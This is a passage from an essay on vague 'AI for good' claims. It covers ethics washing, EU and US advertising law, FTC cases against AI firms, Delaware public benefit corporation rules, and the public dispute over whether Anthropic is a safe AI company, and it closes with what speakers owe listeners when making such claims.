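Birhane's complaint about shielding is an accusation of *ethics washing*, a term modeled on "greenwashing" for using ethical language or projects to look good without changing conduct to match. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger used it in 2019 about a group of 52 experts, including himself, who wrote AI ethics guidelines for the European Commission. He had worked on a list of "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow, and said the phrase was removed from the final text under pressure from industry members.

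Ethics washing can involve true statements and even a good project. A company might fund a program that really does find tumors and publicize it heavily so that nobody looks at how it treats its data workers. To detect ethics washing, we therefore need evidence of what the company would have done without the ethical language. An ethics board that has never delayed a product, for example, probably isn't changing much of what the company does.

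The accusation can also become impossible to disprove, because critics can dismiss anything ethical a company does as publicity, whether it cost the company a little or a lot. Anyone who makes the accusation should be able to point to a specific gap between what the company says and what it does, and to describe what would close it.

Defenders of "AI for good" have a reasonable case. A shared goal attracts donations and draws in engineers who might otherwise spend their careers on advertising. Some projects do produce benefits, as the HIV trial suggests. And if nobody could claim benefits until they were fully proven, true claims would go unheard, especially those of small charities that can't afford a trial. New projects would suffer most, since an untried project can't have results yet.

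But a charity can avoid this problem by saying what it hopes to do. It needs a trial to claim "our AI reduces HIV infections", but not to say "we are trying to reduce HIV infections among homeless young people". If people used the label only to announce a goal, most of the objection to it would disappear. Dropping the label altogether, as Birhane wants, would lose whatever money and talent it attracts, though nobody seems to have measured how much.

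### How the law treats similar claims

The EU already restricts vague claims of this kind about the environment. Since September 27, 2026, rules in EU Directive 2024/825 have barred companies from telling consumers that a product is "green" or "eco-friendly" unless they can show recognized excellent environmental performance, for example with an official ecolabel. Without such proof, a company can't call its packaging "climate-friendly", but it can make a specific claim, such as that it makes the packaging entirely with renewable energy, if that's true. For claims about future environmental performance, it needs a detailed public plan that an independent expert regularly checks.

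A company that markets a chatbot to Europeans as "green AI" therefore needs proof, but the ban doesn't cover the phrase "AI for good". No one has to publish a plan before predicting that AI will cure cancer, either.

In the United States, advertisers must have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they make it. How much evidence they need depends partly on how much harm a false claim would do, how much good a true one would do, and what the evidence would cost to get. Because the requirement varies with these factors and falls short of complete proof, there is little reason to worry that it silences true claims.

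The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces this rule and has applied it to several AI companies. Workado advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate without evidence to support the figure (Goodman and Metrey, 2025, *FTC Issues Final Order Against AI Developer Over False Accuracy Claims*). Fisher Phillips, a law firm, reports that accuracy fell to about 53% outside academic writing, barely better than chance. The FTC alleged that Workado had trained the tool to classify only academic text, while saying that it had also used blog posts and Wikipedia entries. Workado must now have reliable evidence for such claims when it makes them.

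In August 2026, the FTC (2026) finalized orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay $930,000, after accusing them of falsely claiming to offer an AI-powered marketing service called "Active Listening". Advertisers can break the rules against deceptive advertising without meaning to deceive anybody, so the rules cover sincere exaggeration and misleading omissions as well as lies. They can also cover ethical claims, if the claims are specific enough. For example, the FTC settled a case against IntelliVision, which had said that its face recognition software was free of gender and racial bias.

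The claim that a product "makes the world better" usually escapes legal penalty because courts treat it as opinion or *puffery*, a boast too vague for anyone to check or rely on. In 2000, an American appeals court decided that the pizza chain Papa John's slogan "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." was puffery when used on its own, and a claim to better the world is even harder to check. The rule makes sense for pizza, since few people choose their dinner by the slogan, but governments and investors do act on grand claims about AI. The rule also rewards vagueness, since Workado got into trouble for its "98%" claim but would probably have been safe if it had said only that it was making the internet more honest.

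Many of the grandest claims about AI are made outside advertising. An executive's essay about AI and the future of humanity is mostly political speech, which the US Constitution strongly protects. That protection seems right, because few people would want judges to decide whether AI is good for the world.

Companies have less freedom in the documents they use to sell shares to the public. In *Omnicare* (2015), the US Supreme Court held that even a sincere opinion in such a document can mislead if the company leaves out important facts about its basis. Justice Elena Kagan gave the example of a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful but has never asked a lawyer. By the same reasoning, a company might be liable if it told investors its AI was benefiting humanity but left out its own study finding the opposite. A court could still find the claim too vague to matter.

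### Companies with a public purpose

Some AI companies have written a claim of this kind into their charters. Anthropic is a *public benefit corporation*, a for-profit company whose directors must balance stockholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people its conduct materially affects. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, gives that purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

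Software developer Simon Willison read the company's older filings and found slightly different wording in the 2021 original, which contained the phrase "cultural, social and technological improvement" of humanity (Willison, 2026). That phrase was imprecise, but it specified three kinds of improvement. The later wording specifies none, and "long-term" delays the time when anyone could check the claim.

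In Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, such a company must report to its stockholders at least every two years on how it has promoted its purpose and the interests of the people it affects. The report has to include:

1. the board's objectives
2. the standards it chose for measuring progress
3. facts about whether the company met the objectives
4. an assessment of its success

This is more than the law requires of an ordinary company that says it makes the world better. But the board picks the standards it judges itself by, and it doesn't have to publish the report or let an outsider check it unless the company's own rules require that. Delaware law defines a public benefit as a positive effect, or a reduction in a negative one, on at least one category of people or interests other than stockholders in their role as stockholders. That is a gross benefit, so a company can meet the definition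 even if it does more harm than good overall.

### "Not a safe AI company"

On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety and a group of prominent signatories published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control. It says the company uses "safety branding" to win over investors, employees and the public, although it has "quietly weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation". It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and that people must reject its attempt to gain power "in the name of the greater good".

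*Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports over 1,000 signatures within a week. The signatories include safety researchers and accelerationists, who want people to build AI as fast as possible, according to *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026). Presumably the accelerationists don't object to racing as such. People who disagree that much can sign the same sentence partly because "safe", like "better", is incomplete. Anthropic could be far from safe even if it were safer than every rival.

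On its website, Anthropic presents itself as open about AI's risks as well as its benefits. Amodei (2025) says in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* that AI should be "a force for human progress, not peril", and that this means speaking honestly about both. Anthropic also lists outside organizations that have tested its models, including the UK AI Security Institute. These tests are evidence about the models, but they can't show whether the company should be racing to build them.

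Amodei had replied to similar criticism in October, when Nathan Calvin, who campaigns for AI safety, listed nine recent actions by Anthropic that seemed at odds with its image. In the reply, reprinted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei accepted that some of the nine were mistakes. He said most of the rest followed from a long-standing strategy, the "race to the top", in which Anthropic shows that a leading company can build AI responsibly and so raises the standard for its rivals. He also listed safety measures that had cost the company business, such as strict safeguards against biological weapons and support for a California AI safety law when regulation was unpopular.

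These costs are decent evidence that Anthropic isn't bullshitting, because a company that didn't care whether its claims were true would have little reason to incur them. They are weaker evidence that Anthropic is safe, since Clifford's shipowner could have spent a fortune on lifeboats and still sent out a ship that was likely to sink.

The individual charges are easier to judge than the conclusion. Anthropic did weaken a pledge when, in February 2026, it dropped its commitment to pause on its own if it could not make its models safe enough. It argued that the world could end up less safe if one company paused while less careful ones continued. The charge that it did this "quietly" seems unfair, since Anthropic published that reason with the new policy. Even Mowshowitz, a critic, writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company was more explicit than before that it would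 keep pace with its rivals.

The charge about regulation is partly about motives, and the record is mixed. Anthropic supported the California law, but it also gave Congress a draft bill that would have overridden many state laws.

The charge about branding depends on what Anthropic tells people when it is selling something. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the company plays down the danger in its share offering documents, which mention the risk to human existence only briefly but present self-improving AI as essential to the business. Nate Soares, who signed the statement and runs an institute that warns about superintelligence, makes a similar complaint about interviews in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026). In September, he writes, the journalist Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he believed AI could kill all humans. Soares says Amodei changed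 the subject, and came closest to answering when he said the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high". A year earlier, Amodei had put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%. He may have changed his mind, or may not consider 25% high, but many viewers would have wanted the number.

The statement has omissions of its own. It leaves out all the costly measures on Amodei's list and doesn't specify what Anthropic would have to do to count as safe. It gives the signatories' affiliations, so readers can see that some of them run other AI companies, but it lists Hendrycks only as the head of the Center for AI Safety. He has also advised Elon Musk's xAI, a rival of Anthropic, for a token salary. Readers might have wanted to know this, although it doesn't make any of the charges false.

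### What a speaker owes

How much a person should say depends on what others will do because of it. A grandmother who says that AI makes the world better because it reads her letters aloud doesn't owe anyone a list of its victims. Someone who is selling shares, asking for a law or persuading a hospital to change how it treats patients owes them a good deal more:

- the systems, the people, the comparison, the period and the standard of benefit that the claim is about
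- who loses, and roughly how much
- what the speaker stands to gain if people believe the claim
- a result that would change the speaker's mind

The last of these protects best against bullshit, because a person who doesn't care about the truth has no such result to offer. It is also the one speakers most often leave out. It needn't be a single decisive experiment.

The manager of a Swedish screening program could meet all four requirements in a short paragraph:

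*In our 2021–22 trial, breast screening with AI found 338 cancers among about 53,000 women, compared with 262 in a group of the same size whose scans two radiologists read. Some of the additional women may have had treatment they didn't need. My program saves money if you believe me. I would change my mind if longer follow-up showed more advanced cancers in the AI group.*

Critics owe their listeners the same. "AI is ruining education" is as vague as "AI makes the world better", and a teacher who believes it could say this instead:

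*Turkish high school students who practiced math with an ordinary chatbot did worse on a later exam than students who used textbooks. A chatbot that gave only hints did no such harm, and banning both would take the hints away from students who have nobody else to ask. I teach math, and I could lose my job if schools decide that chatbots can do it. I would change my mind about ordinary chatbots if students who had used them for a full year did as well as the others on an exam without AI.*
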